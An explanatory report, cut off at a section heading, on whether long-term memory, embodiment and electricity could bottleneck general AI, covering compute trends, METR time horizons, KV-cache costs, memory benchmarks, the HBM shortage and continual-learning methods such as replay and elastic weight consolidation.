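# Memory, embodiment and electricity as possible bottlenecks on the way to general AI

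## What could hold back general AI, and what the constraints are measured against

General AI (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) is AI that matches people across all the abilities a given definition lists. The closest systems today are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and other data and can then write, reason, program and operate software. These models have improved fast, and most explanations start with computing power. But three other things often come up as possible obstacles: the models do not keep learning from experience after release, they have no bodies, and the data centres that run them may not get enough electricity.

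How much memory, embodiment and electricity matter as possible bottlenecks depends on the definition of general AI and on how fast the rest of the field is moving.

### What counts as general AI

Some definitions of general AI list cognitive abilities, such as reasoning, memory, perception and language, and set a human standard for each. *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, defines general intelligence more simply as AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a skilled human. More elaborate definitions score each ability separately, and one such score, which covers ten abilities, is important to the argument about memory.

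Other definitions are based on jobs instead of abilities. Under these definitions, general AI is a system that does mainly non-physical work, such as accounting, programming or legal drafting, as well as a good professional does. This differs from a test of abilities because a job continues for months, depends on colleagues and on past decisions that people only partly remember, and includes few self-contained problems.

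Some definitions also count physical tasks, so a general AI would have to cook, nurse patients and wire a house as well. Looser definitions often don't specify whether physical tasks count. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, for instance, describes AGI as a level at which automated systems outperform humans on "most tasks", without specifying which ones.

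Whether general AI requires advances in robotics depends on whether its definition includes physical tasks. In a post about task length, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, put the "time horizon" of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model, at about two minutes for real-world coffee-making. This means the model had roughly an even chance of completing a coffee-making job that takes a person two minutes. A successor might write software, draft contracts and run research projects as well as any professional, yet be no better at making coffee. It would count as general AI under a definition limited to desk jobs, and nobody would have to build a robot first. If the definition included physical tasks, the successor would not qualify, and the arrival of general AI would depend on robot hands, robot training data and robot factories.

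Desk work and kitchen work differ less sharply than the example suggests, because poor perception also limits models at a screen. In the same METR post, time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, partly for this reason.

### Training compute and algorithmic efficiency

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x per year since 2020 (90% interval 4x to 6x), doubling every 5.2 months and increasing by a factor of about 10,000 over the whole period. The largest known run on its list is xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5×10²⁶ operations.

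Developers got this growth by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better chips. Most of it came from higher spending. Since 2023, chip performance per dollar has improved about 49% a year, while training costs have risen about 3.5x a year. Multiplied together, these rates give about 5.2x a year, close to the growth in training compute.

AI progress also depends on algorithmic efficiency, which means getting the same result from less compute. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a new training method reaches last year's test score with a third of last year's operations. A developer who also has five times as many operations available can then train as if with fifteen times as many. Forecasters often call the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency "effective compute".

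Epoch AI argues in *AI in 2030* that the most useful algorithmic ideas are the ones that let developers use more compute, and that some evidence suggests researchers need growing compute to find them. It also calls this dependence on compute a key uncertainty, since capabilities could improve faster than it projects if compute turned out not to be the bottleneck.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks of work with internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express, METR estimated that the models' benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80%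 of the acceleration came from using AI in the research itself. If that is right, Anthropic has been getting more capability from each increase in compute than it used to, as would be expected if its algorithms (or data) had improved.

However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, according to Naam's summary of their analysis in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

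### METR's time horizon

Compute is an input, and the most widely used measure of output is METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 managed tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, and GPT-5 managed tasks of around three hours. An eight-hour task might be rewriting a piece of trading software to run on graphics chips without losing any of its functions.

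METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks (nearly all of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity) and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs an AI agent on each task six times. Then it fits a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t*:

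$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln H - \ln t)}}$$

When *t* equals *H*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so *H* is the 50% time horizon. The parameter *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, $H \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$, comes from the same curve rather than a separate measurement.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copied METR's data in October 2026, lists these values:

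| Horizon (95% interval) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4 h) | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6 h) | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6 h) |
| At 80% success | 49 min (21–105 min) | 66 min (32–132 min) | 70 min (27–170 min) |

Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is near the limit of what the old test could measure. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a human about a working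 week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is third-hand, and the interval around the estimate was already very wide at 12 hours, so it probably supports nothing more precise than "some days".

The time horizon does not measure how long an agent can work unattended; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

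The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR may also have had stronger people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too. Even a steady doubling need not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes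 to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how well agents did on real work, the company's own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. That is fast improvement, but it means agents succeed half the time on tasks of a few hours, whereas the benchmark puts that point at about a week. For the stricter 80% success rate, Naam gets task lengths of 16 minutes at OpenAI (after adjusting upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools) and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer.

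Some of that gap arises because METR's human times are those of a capable newcomer, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference still leaves a factor of three or four, presumably because real work is messier than tasks a computer can mark. The November tests also suggest this. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

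The horizon is an awkward measure of bottlenecks because its standard tasks don't test every ability that might be one. The tasks are self-contained, so a model doesn't need to remember anything from last week, and none involves physical work. The horizon could therefore keep doubling for years without any progress in long-term memory or robotics.

### Binding constraints, and how they delay

A binding constraint is the input or ability whose shortage limits progress at a given time, so that more of anything else would not help much. A company with chips but no power to run them gains nothing from buying more chips. Once the power arrives, something else will become the constraint, perhaps chips. Epoch AI thinks compute currently limits general-purpose language models more than data does, since developers can turn to other kinds of data and use compute to generate more.

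It is hard to tell which constraint is limiting progress, apparently even from inside an AI company. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but also that METR's understanding of possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment and that it has no confidence in the conclusion. The finding also concerns progress on well-defined tasks, so it is little evidence about memory over months and none about physical work in places such as kitchens.

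Memory, electricity and embodiment would hold back general AI in different ways. Long-term memory is a missing ability. Nobody has a settled method for letting a model keep learning from its work for months, and more money would fund more attempts to find one without guaranteeing when they will succeed. Electricity is an input whose supply may grow too slowly. Building a power station requires no scientific discovery, and electricity affects capability only through the computing it powers. Embodiment is partly a requirement set by how general AI is defined, since some definitions include physical tasks such as making coffee.

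These categories overlap. Developers can partly make up for missing memory by letting a model reread a long record of earlier work, but that takes computing power. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists measurements in which the delay before GPT-5.6's first word of output grows with the square of the input's length. A memory problem can therefore add to the demand for chips and electricity. Robots face both a missing ability, because they need perception and motor skills that current models lack, and a supply constraint, because they have to be manufactured in large numbers. Some researchers also think that intelligence itself needs a body, and if they are right, embodiment matters under every definition of general AI.

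These constraints don't necessarily limit how capable AI can become, because a slow-growing input may only delay progress. Epoch AI projects that the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times the training compute of the leading models at the time of its report. That increase takes 4.3 years if training compute grows 5x a year, but 8.3 years if it grows only as fast as the installed capacity of leading AI chips, which is about 2.3x a year. At the slower rate, a developer would get the same model four years later.

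The slower rate may not apply immediately. Epoch AI estimates that a single frontier run uses about 2.5% of installed capacity, so its share could rise fortyfold. If runs keep growing 4x to 5x a year while the stock of chips grows 2.3x, that room would last about five to seven years, and less in practice, because no developer will get every chip in the world for one run. Training runs may stop getting longer before then, since Epoch AI expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months by around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so that growth could slow once runs reach the limit, unless developers add chips faster.

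A missing discovery causes a less predictable delay because there is no growth rate to extrapolate. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a recent example. According to Epoch AI, many researchers had predicted that models would need to make better use of computing when answering, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) then made this far more effective, with breakthrough results on several benchmarks. Researchers foresaw the need, but the timing of the advance was much harder to predict. In principle, the wait for a memory method could be long enough to amount to a cap, though the failure to find one so far does not show that it will be.

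The delays can overlap. If the necessary compute is six years away, a working form of memory is four years away, and people pursue both at once, together they delay general AI by six years, not ten. This holds only if the two efforts are independent. If researchers need large experiments to discover how to give models a memory, a shortage of electricity would delay memory as well as compute.

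## How current models remember: weights, context and external notes

A deployed language model has access to a lot of information, but this does not yet amount to a working long-term memory. Some of the information is in the weights, the numbers set during training. Some is in the context window, the text and other input the model can take into account at one time. The rest is outside the model, in files and databases that software can search.

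After a security incident, a programming team bans `eval()`, a function that runs any text it receives as program code. A programmer mentions the ban to an AI assistant in passing. Weeks later, she asks the assistant for a calculator that works out the sums users type in, which is easiest to build with `eval()`. Whether the assistant respects the ban depends on which of these places the information went to, and whether it comes back at the right moment. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested memory systems on situations like this in *RAG in a Trenchcoat*.

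### Weights

During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Many documents about programming explain `eval()`, so the weights come to encode what it does and why it is dangerous. The model can recall this without a search because it uses the weights to calculate every token it writes.

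Putting information into the weights requires an expensive training run, but using it afterwards costs little per user. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion weights, which take up 500 GB in the setup that Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) analyses. The chips have to read the weights at each step of generating text, but one reading can serve hundreds of users.

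The ban on `eval()` isn't in the weights, because it is private and came after training. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of gap with questions about customised websites. Without records of earlier work on those sites, the best model answered only 14.1% of the questions correctly. The true gap may be a little smaller, since the benchmark kept only questions that at least two of four leading models got wrong.

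A developer could train the ban into the weights after release. But the survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that a fact is hard to find or delete once training has spread it across the weights, and that repeated updates can damage older abilities. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that try to avoid such damage. For now, most agents run on fixed weights, according to *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026).

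### Attention and the KV cache

If the programmer mentions the ban and asks for the calculator in the same conversation, the ban is in the context window, so the model can use it without any training.

It does this through a calculation called attention. For each token, every attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far. The better a key matches, the more that token's value contributes to the result:

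$$\text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_i e^{q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here *q* is the current query, *kⱼ* and *vⱼ* are the key and value of token *j*, and *d* is the length of the query and key lists. The shares *aⱼ* add up to one. When the model reaches the line of code that works out the sum, a strong match with the words about the ban can change what it writes.

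The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the system stores them instead of recomputing them for each new token. This store is the KV cache, and its size in bytes is:

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{bytes per number} \times \text{tokens}$$

The first 2 in the formula counts the key and the value stored for each token. A head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value list. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, or about 328 GB for a million tokens.

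One user's million-token context would not fit on a single AI chip, even if the weights took up no room. Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's 72-chip racks work out to about 186 GB of memory per GB200 chip and 288 GB per chip for the newer GB300. A whole GB300 rack with 500 GB of weights in memory would have room for about 60 such users, or about 7,700 users with 8,000 tokens each.

Designers can shrink the cache by reducing the factors in the formula. Using eight key-value heads already saves memory because several queries share each set of keys and values; with 64 separate sets, the cache would be eight times as large. Other designs reduce the number of layers that need a growing cache. According to Epoch AI, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 have three linear attention layers for every full-attention layer. Linear attention condenses earlier text into a fixed-size summary. With the same ratio, only 20 of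 the example's 80 layers would need a growing cache, and a million tokens would take about 82 GB.

Kimi K2.6 compresses the keys and values instead. Epoch AI estimates the model's cache at 280 MB for 8,000 tokens, or 35 GB per million. This is about a ninth of the 328 GB in the example, partly because Epoch AI assumes one byte per number instead of two. The compression roughly quadruples the arithmetic needed for attention per token.

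Some models also use sliding-window layers, which attend only to recent tokens, so their cache stops growing once the window is full. A passing remark about `eval()` could be lost from such a window or from a fixed-size summary, which is probably one reason hybrid models keep some layers that can attend to the whole context. Sparse attention, as in GLM-5.3-Flash, selects tokens from anywhere in the context. This saves computation but not necessarily storage, since the model might need any earlier token later.

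### The cost of a long context

A model has to process the whole input before it writes its first word. With full attention, it compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

In September 2026, Jason Li of Epoch AI measured how this affects waiting times. Li sent four models between 30 and 112 requests each, with inputs of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens of text from Project Gutenberg, an online library of free books. The models had reasoning switched off and only had to answer "OK". A different number near the start of each prompt prevented the providers from reusing earlier calculations, and Li shuffled the order of short and long inputs so that changes in server traffic would affect both. Li then fitted this curve to the time before the first word arrived:

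$$\text{delay} = \alpha + \beta x + \gamma x^2$$

In this formula, *x* is the input length in millions of tokens, and *γ* is the quadratic part. For GPT-5.6 Sol, *γ* was 10.4 seconds; for Claude Sonnet 5 it was indistinguishable from zero. The fitted curves imply these delays:

| Model | Total delay at 850,000 tokens | Delay from 10,000 more tokens, at 100,000 | At 1 million | At 10 million (extrapolated) |
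|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11 s | 0.07 s | 0.22 s | 1.66 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18 s | 0.14 s | 0.32 s | 2.20 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11 s | 0.13 s | 0.13 s | 0.13 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20 s | 0.22 s | 0.22 s | 0.22 s |

Within the current limit of about a million tokens, Terra is about as fast as Sonnet and Opus is the slowest of the four, so quadratic growth doesn't make the GPT models slower than the Claude models. It would at much longer contexts. Extrapolating the curves to ten million tokens gives a wait of about 19 minutes for Sol and a little over two minutes for Sonnet, although Epoch AI treats this extrapolation as a stress test, not a forecast.

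The measurements include queueing and network time, and those for Opus are noisy enough that some curvature is possible. Epoch AI also found a clear quadratic term for GPT-6 Astra. The quadratic term was 59% smaller for GPT-6.1 Sol than for GPT-6 Sol, so OpenAI may be changing its designs too.

Long contexts also cost more, because an agent sends its history again with every request. Providers charge less for text they still have cached. Even so, at Opus 5 prices, a request with 1,000 new tokens and 1,000 tokens of output costs about 8 cents with 100,000 cached tokens and about 48 cents with 900,000. At 500 such requests a day, the agent would cost about $41 a day with the smaller context and $241 with the larger one. OpenAI doubles its input price above 272,000 tokens, and its coding agent, Codex, by default replaces the history with a summary before it reaches that length. If the summary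 leaves out the ban on `eval()`, the model no longer has that instruction in its context.

Even if the ban stays in the window, the model may overlook it. Models now do well on documents of moderate length. Kimi K3 has the best score, 88.7%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, which tests reasoning over 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Long histories in which facts keep changing are harder. In *MemTrace* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered 66% of questions about current facts early in a history, but only 40% once the history had filled up.

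Newer models seem to lose less accuracy when they read a whole conversation instead of selected passages. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-30B, a fairly small 2025 model, up to 100,000 tokens of conversation at once. It scored 24% on a memory test called BEAM, compared with 56% when software first picked out the relevant passages. Fu and colleagues got 51% from GPT-6 Luna when they gave it the whole history, and 54% with their own memory system. The two groups marked BEAM somewhat differently, and Zhou and colleagues cut off the oldest text when a history was too long, so the improvement between models may be smaller than these scores suggest.

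### Searching old conversations and keeping notes

In a new conversation, the context window no longer contains the ban. For the assistant to use it weeks later, software has to save it and copy it back into the window at the right time.

The simplest method is to save the transcript and search it, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software cuts the history into blocks, and a small model turns each block into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When the programmer asks for a calculator, the software compares her request with the blocks by meaning, and often by shared keywords too, then adds the best matches to the prompt. BRIDGE, a deliberately simple system by Liu and colleagues, also stores a short model-written note about each block. It finds the ten best blocks and adds them to the prompt in date order, three as full text and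 the others as notes. This takes about 5,000 to 7,000 tokens per question, while the full history would take 17 to 154 times as many.

Other systems have a model decide what to remember. LangMem and Mem0 extract separate facts, such as "the team has banned `eval()`". In Fu and colleagues' SoMem, an agent keeps linked documents on topics it chooses and revises them as things change. Each statement has a date and a link to the original conversation. A short file of standing requirements goes into the prompt for every question, so a ban in that file would reach the model without a search. These notes are ordinary text, so another model can take them over, unlike a saved KV cache, which works only with the model that produced it.

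Making the notes takes extra computation, in some systems hours for each conversation, and the benefit is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues compared six note-making systems with a plain search of the original history, and none beat the best plain search. On LongMemEval-S, another memory test, the best note-making system scored 64% and the best plain search 78%. A better search model accounted for 15 points of the plain search's score. Fu and colleagues found more support for notes, since SoMem's accuracy fell when they removed its topic documents. But it fell further when they removed the original conversations, so discarding the originals looks like a mistake whether or not notes help.

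Notes can fail because the model left something out when writing them, or because a later search didn't find the relevant note. To tell these apart, Zhou and colleagues bypassed each system's search and measured how well its stored memories could support an answer. Some systems had apparently lost the necessary details while making their notes, while others had stored the details but couldn't retrieve them.

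*Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) describes one failed search. After 45 conversations totaling about 78,000 words, a user asked how many different doctors she had visited. The answer was three, and the evidence was in three of the conversations. A basic search by meaning returned ten conversations but none of these three, and the model replied that there was no record of any doctor's visits. A wider search found all three conversations. The model then had to work out that two mentions of Dr. Patel referred to the same person and that a colonoscopy the user was only considering didn't count.

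Notes can also become outdated. If the team lifts its ban on `eval()`, an old note could lead the assistant to keep avoiding it unnecessarily.

### Tests of memory over long histories

LongMemEval is a test with 500 questions, each about a long series of chats between a user and an assistant. Some questions ask for a single detail, while others require combining several chats, working out dates or using the latest version of a fact that changed. Thirty have no answer in the history, and the model should decline to answer them. *Back to Basics* (2026) reports that histories in the smaller version, LongMemEval-S, average about 48 chats and 104,000 tokens. The larger version has about 500 chats and a million tokens per question.

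The smaller version is nearly solved. Chanhnourack's system got 479 and 475 of the 500 questions right in two runs with a Claude Opus model. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 95.6%, without naming the version it used, and *MemStrata* (2026) reports 95% with a 27-billion-weight model that runs locally. The order of the top systems means little, because when Chanhnourack had the same judge model mark the same answers again, three verdicts changed, more than the gap between some of the leaders. Chanhnourack also used all 500 questions while developing the system, so the system might do worse on new ones.

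It is less clear how much of these scores comes from the memory system and how much from the model that reads the results. *Agent Zero Memory* found that eight different models scored within 3.4 points of each other, and credits the memory system. In Chanhnourack's audit, different reader setups got from 93 to 479 questions right with the same retrieved text. Those setups differed in tools and extra context as well as in the model, but the spread is too large to assume that the choice of model doesn't matter.

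*Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) introduced BEAM, which uses histories of 128,000 to 10 million tokens to test ten abilities, including putting events in order, following old instructions and noticing contradictions. In Fu and colleagues' comparison on the shortest version, SoMem had the highest overall score, at 54%. It scored 86% on following preferences, but 37% on contradictions and only 24% on recognising that the history had no answer. The marking may explain part of that last score. Zhou and colleagues found that BEAM's released instructions for the judge model left out the question, and they had to clarify that saying the information is absent can be a proper answer.

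LongMemEval-V2 tests something closer to the memory a job requires. Wu and colleagues wrote 451 questions about work that AI agents had done on websites. The records of that work run to as many as 115 million tokens, over 100 times what fits in the context window of GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. Their best system stored the records as files and had a coding agent search them. It answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for the strongest existing RAG system, but took about two minutes per question.

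Better search would probably not fix the weakest results in that test, because the agent often couldn't draw the lesson from relevant records even when it had them. When Wu and colleagues gave a coding agent only the records that contained the answers, it got 99% of the questions about page layouts and similar details right, but only 52% of those about recurring pitfalls.

Most of these tests check whether a system can answer questions about the past. Real users rarely ask which functions their team has banned; they ask for a calculator. Liu and colleagues therefore had assistants do ordinary tasks that depended on something in the history, without mentioning it in the request. Each type of task had 20 scenarios:

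| What the assistant had to do | LangMem (separate facts) | BRIDGE (notes on blocks) | Strong model reading the full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a rule mentioned once | 80% | 35% | 90% |
| Respect a ban mentioned once | 90% | 55% | 95% |
| Follow a coding style shown only in examples | 47% | 81% | 95% |
| Follow a procedure shown only in examples | 55% | 88% | 84% |
| Still apply a rule after five exchanges | 75% | 40% | 95% |

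A system that stores "the team has banned `eval()`" as a separate fact usually follows the ban, but it tends to miss habits that nobody ever put into words. BRIDGE has the opposite weakness. In the scenarios with a rule to apply, it found the right block all 20 times, but the model often didn't follow the rule. When Liu and colleagues added a step that listed any standing rules at the top of the prompt, the pass rate rose from 53% to 95%. This suggests that some apparent memory failures are caused by how the information is presented to the model. The scenarios are synthetic, though, and the researchers draw no conclusions from differences of less than about 15 points.

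Following a procedure after seeing four examples is the closest any of these tests comes to learning on the job. None of them measures whether an agent improves with practice, for instance whether it builds its hundredth calculator better or faster than its first. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) partly addresses this with a test that scores how an agent's actions change a simulated world, rather than scoring its answers. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes comparing an agent that keeps its memory through a series of tasks with a copy that starts afresh each time. If the first agent outperformed the copy by a growing margin, the difference would show how much experience had helped. An agent could score 96% on LongMemEval and still show no improvement in that comparison.

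### High-bandwidth memory and its shortage

While a model is writing, its weights and KV cache are normally in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of ordinary memory chips (DRAM) stacked and connected so that the processor can read data much faster. Speed matters because the processor has to reread the weights and each user's cache for every step of writing, and in Epoch AI's model of this process, the reading takes longer than the arithmetic.

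Long contexts therefore reduce how much text the same hardware can produce. Epoch AI estimated that if all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 ran Kimi K2.6, they could generate 20 billion tokens per second with inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with inputs of 128,000. Output falls by a factor of 40 when the input is 16 times longer, because the longer input requires both more reading and more arithmetic.

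HBM is scarce partly because it needs about three to four times as many silicon wafers per bit as DDR5, the standard memory in new computers (TechInsights, *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking*, 2026). The consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026) reports that the three main suppliers had effectively committed their 2026 output, and that major new SK Hynix plants would reach volume production only in 2028 or 2029.

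Forecasts of how long the shortage will last have lengthened. In late 2025, SK Hynix expected it to continue through late 2027 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). In 2026 the chairman of its parent group, Chey Tae-won, spoke of another four to five years, with wafer supply more than 20% below demand, according to the distributor IBS Electronics. Memory makers benefit when customers expect scarcity and sign long contracts, so their forecasts may be too long. But new capacity takes at least two years to build, and manufacturers are wary of building too much.

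The shortage can hold back the supply of AI chips, since each one needs HBM. This makes memory, alongside electricity, a possible main limit on computing power. One memory executive told Reuters that the shortage would delay future data-centre projects. However, AI companies are well placed to get the memory that is available. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* notes that the large technology firms can afford the high prices and secure future supplies. Makers of phones and personal computers are more exposed.

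So far, the capacity to run long contexts has grown rapidly despite the shortage. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips was growing 4.1x a year, faster than their computing power. In November it found that capacity for agent-style work had grown 4.6x in a year. Demand may still be growing faster than supply, at about 10x a year based on rough indicators. But better designs can make up for a lot of missing hardware. Cutting the cache to a ninth, as in the comparison with Kimi K2.6, eases the load of reading it about as much as a year and a half of growth in total memory bandwidth would. The shortage therefore probably does more to make long contexts expensive and limit how many people can use them at once than to limit their length.

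## Ways of letting a model learn after release

An assistant can use notes to remember that a programming team has banned `eval()`, but the notes don't change its weights. With continual learning, the model would keep learning from its work without losing the abilities it already had. Most continual learning methods update some of the weights after release. The main difficulty is that an update that improves one ability tends to damage others.

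### Catastrophic forgetting

Suppose a network has a single weight, *w*, and gets task A right when *w* is 2 and task B right when *w* is 5. Training on task A sets *w* to 2. Training on task B then moves it to 5, because task B's examples contain no information about errors on task A. The network is now off by 3 on task A. This loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material is called catastrophic forgetting. Training on both tasks together would have set *w* to 3.5, off by 1.5 on each.

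A second weight makes a better solution possible. Say task A needs *w₁* = 2 and doesn't use *w₂*, while task B needs *w₁* + *w₂* = 5. The values 2 and 3 solve both tasks, but ordinary training doesn't reach them. If the weights are 2 and 0 after task A, training on task B raises both by the same amount, because each affects the error equally. Training stops at 3.5 and 1.5, which solves task B but leaves task A with an error of 1.5.

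Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) argue in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that a network with many weights probably has a solution to a new task close to its solution to the old one. Language models have billions of weights, so they should have many solutions that suit both old and new tasks. The problem is steering training towards one of them.

Freezing every weight would prevent forgetting, but the network would then learn nothing new. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability and plasticity. A network can also lose plasticity even if its weights aren't frozen. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski et al., 2026) distinguishes forgetting from this loss of plasticity, in which the changes left by earlier learning gradually make a network worse at learning new things.

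In language models, forgetting affects skills as well as facts. Hou and colleagues review experiments in which researchers fine-tuned (further trained) models with 1 billion to 7 billion weights on one set of instructions after another. The models lost domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and the larger ones lost more. In another test, called TRACE, training on a series of new tasks also weakened models' safety training and their ability to follow instructions. Models may still have some of the knowledge they seem to have lost, though. A later study found that part of the loss was recoverable because the model had only stopped applying its knowledge to the task, and that freezing the lowest layers largely prevented this.

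### Replaying old data and protecting important weights

The simplest remedy is replay, which means mixing examples from earlier training into the new material. If training on task B also includes examples of task A, errors on task A pull *w₁* back to 2, and the weights settle at 2 and 3.

Replay, which mixes old training data in with the new, has worked on models with up to 10 billion weights. Hou and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers continued pretraining two models, with 405 million and 10 billion weights, on new text. They raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) again and mixed in a small amount of the original data. The models learned the new text and performed almost as well on the old text as before. AI companies also mix old data with new when they update their models, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in the magazine Transformer.

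But replay gets harder as the number of tasks grows, because there is more data to store and replay. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) notes that replay also becomes increasingly delicate because current models go through several rounds of training with different aims.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, protects old abilities without replaying their data. It adds a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most to the old task. While the network trains on task B, the method minimises this loss:

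$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}\right)^2$$

*θ* stands for all the weights, and the first term is the ordinary error on task B. The second term adds up a penalty for each weight *i*. The brackets contain the difference between the weight's current value and *θ\*_{A,i}*, its value after training on task A. *F_i*, the Fisher information, measures how much the weight mattered to task A, and *λ* sets how important the old task is relative to the new one. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value like a spring, which is stiffer for weights that mattered more to task A.

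In the example with two weights, *F* is 2 for *w₁* and 0 for *w₂*, which task A doesn't use. Only *w₁* has a spring, so training moves *w₂* and reaches *w₁* = 2 and *w₂* = 3, which solves both tasks. If both weights had equally stiff springs (with *F* = 2 and *λ* = 1), training would stop at *w₁* = 3 and *w₂* = 1, off by 1 on each task. Calculating *F* for large networks takes little compute, but the method treats each weight separately, so it can miss cases where two weights matter only in combination.

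Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits. Each new task shuffled the pixels of every image in a different fixed order, so the network had to learn to recognise the digits again. With ordinary training, the network lost accuracy on earlier tasks. Penalising changes to all weights equally left it too little freedom to learn new ones. With EWC, it learned many tasks in a row with only a modest rise in errors.

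The second test used ten Atari video games, with one point for human-level play on each. Agents with EWC learned several games, while agents without it never learned more than one at a time and their total stayed below one point. The system had to calculate *F* each time the game changed, so it included a component that recognised which game was running. An assistant's work is not divided as clearly into separate tasks. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the original study on similar digit tasks, in a paper also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and found that it makes learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

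### Layers that update while the model reads

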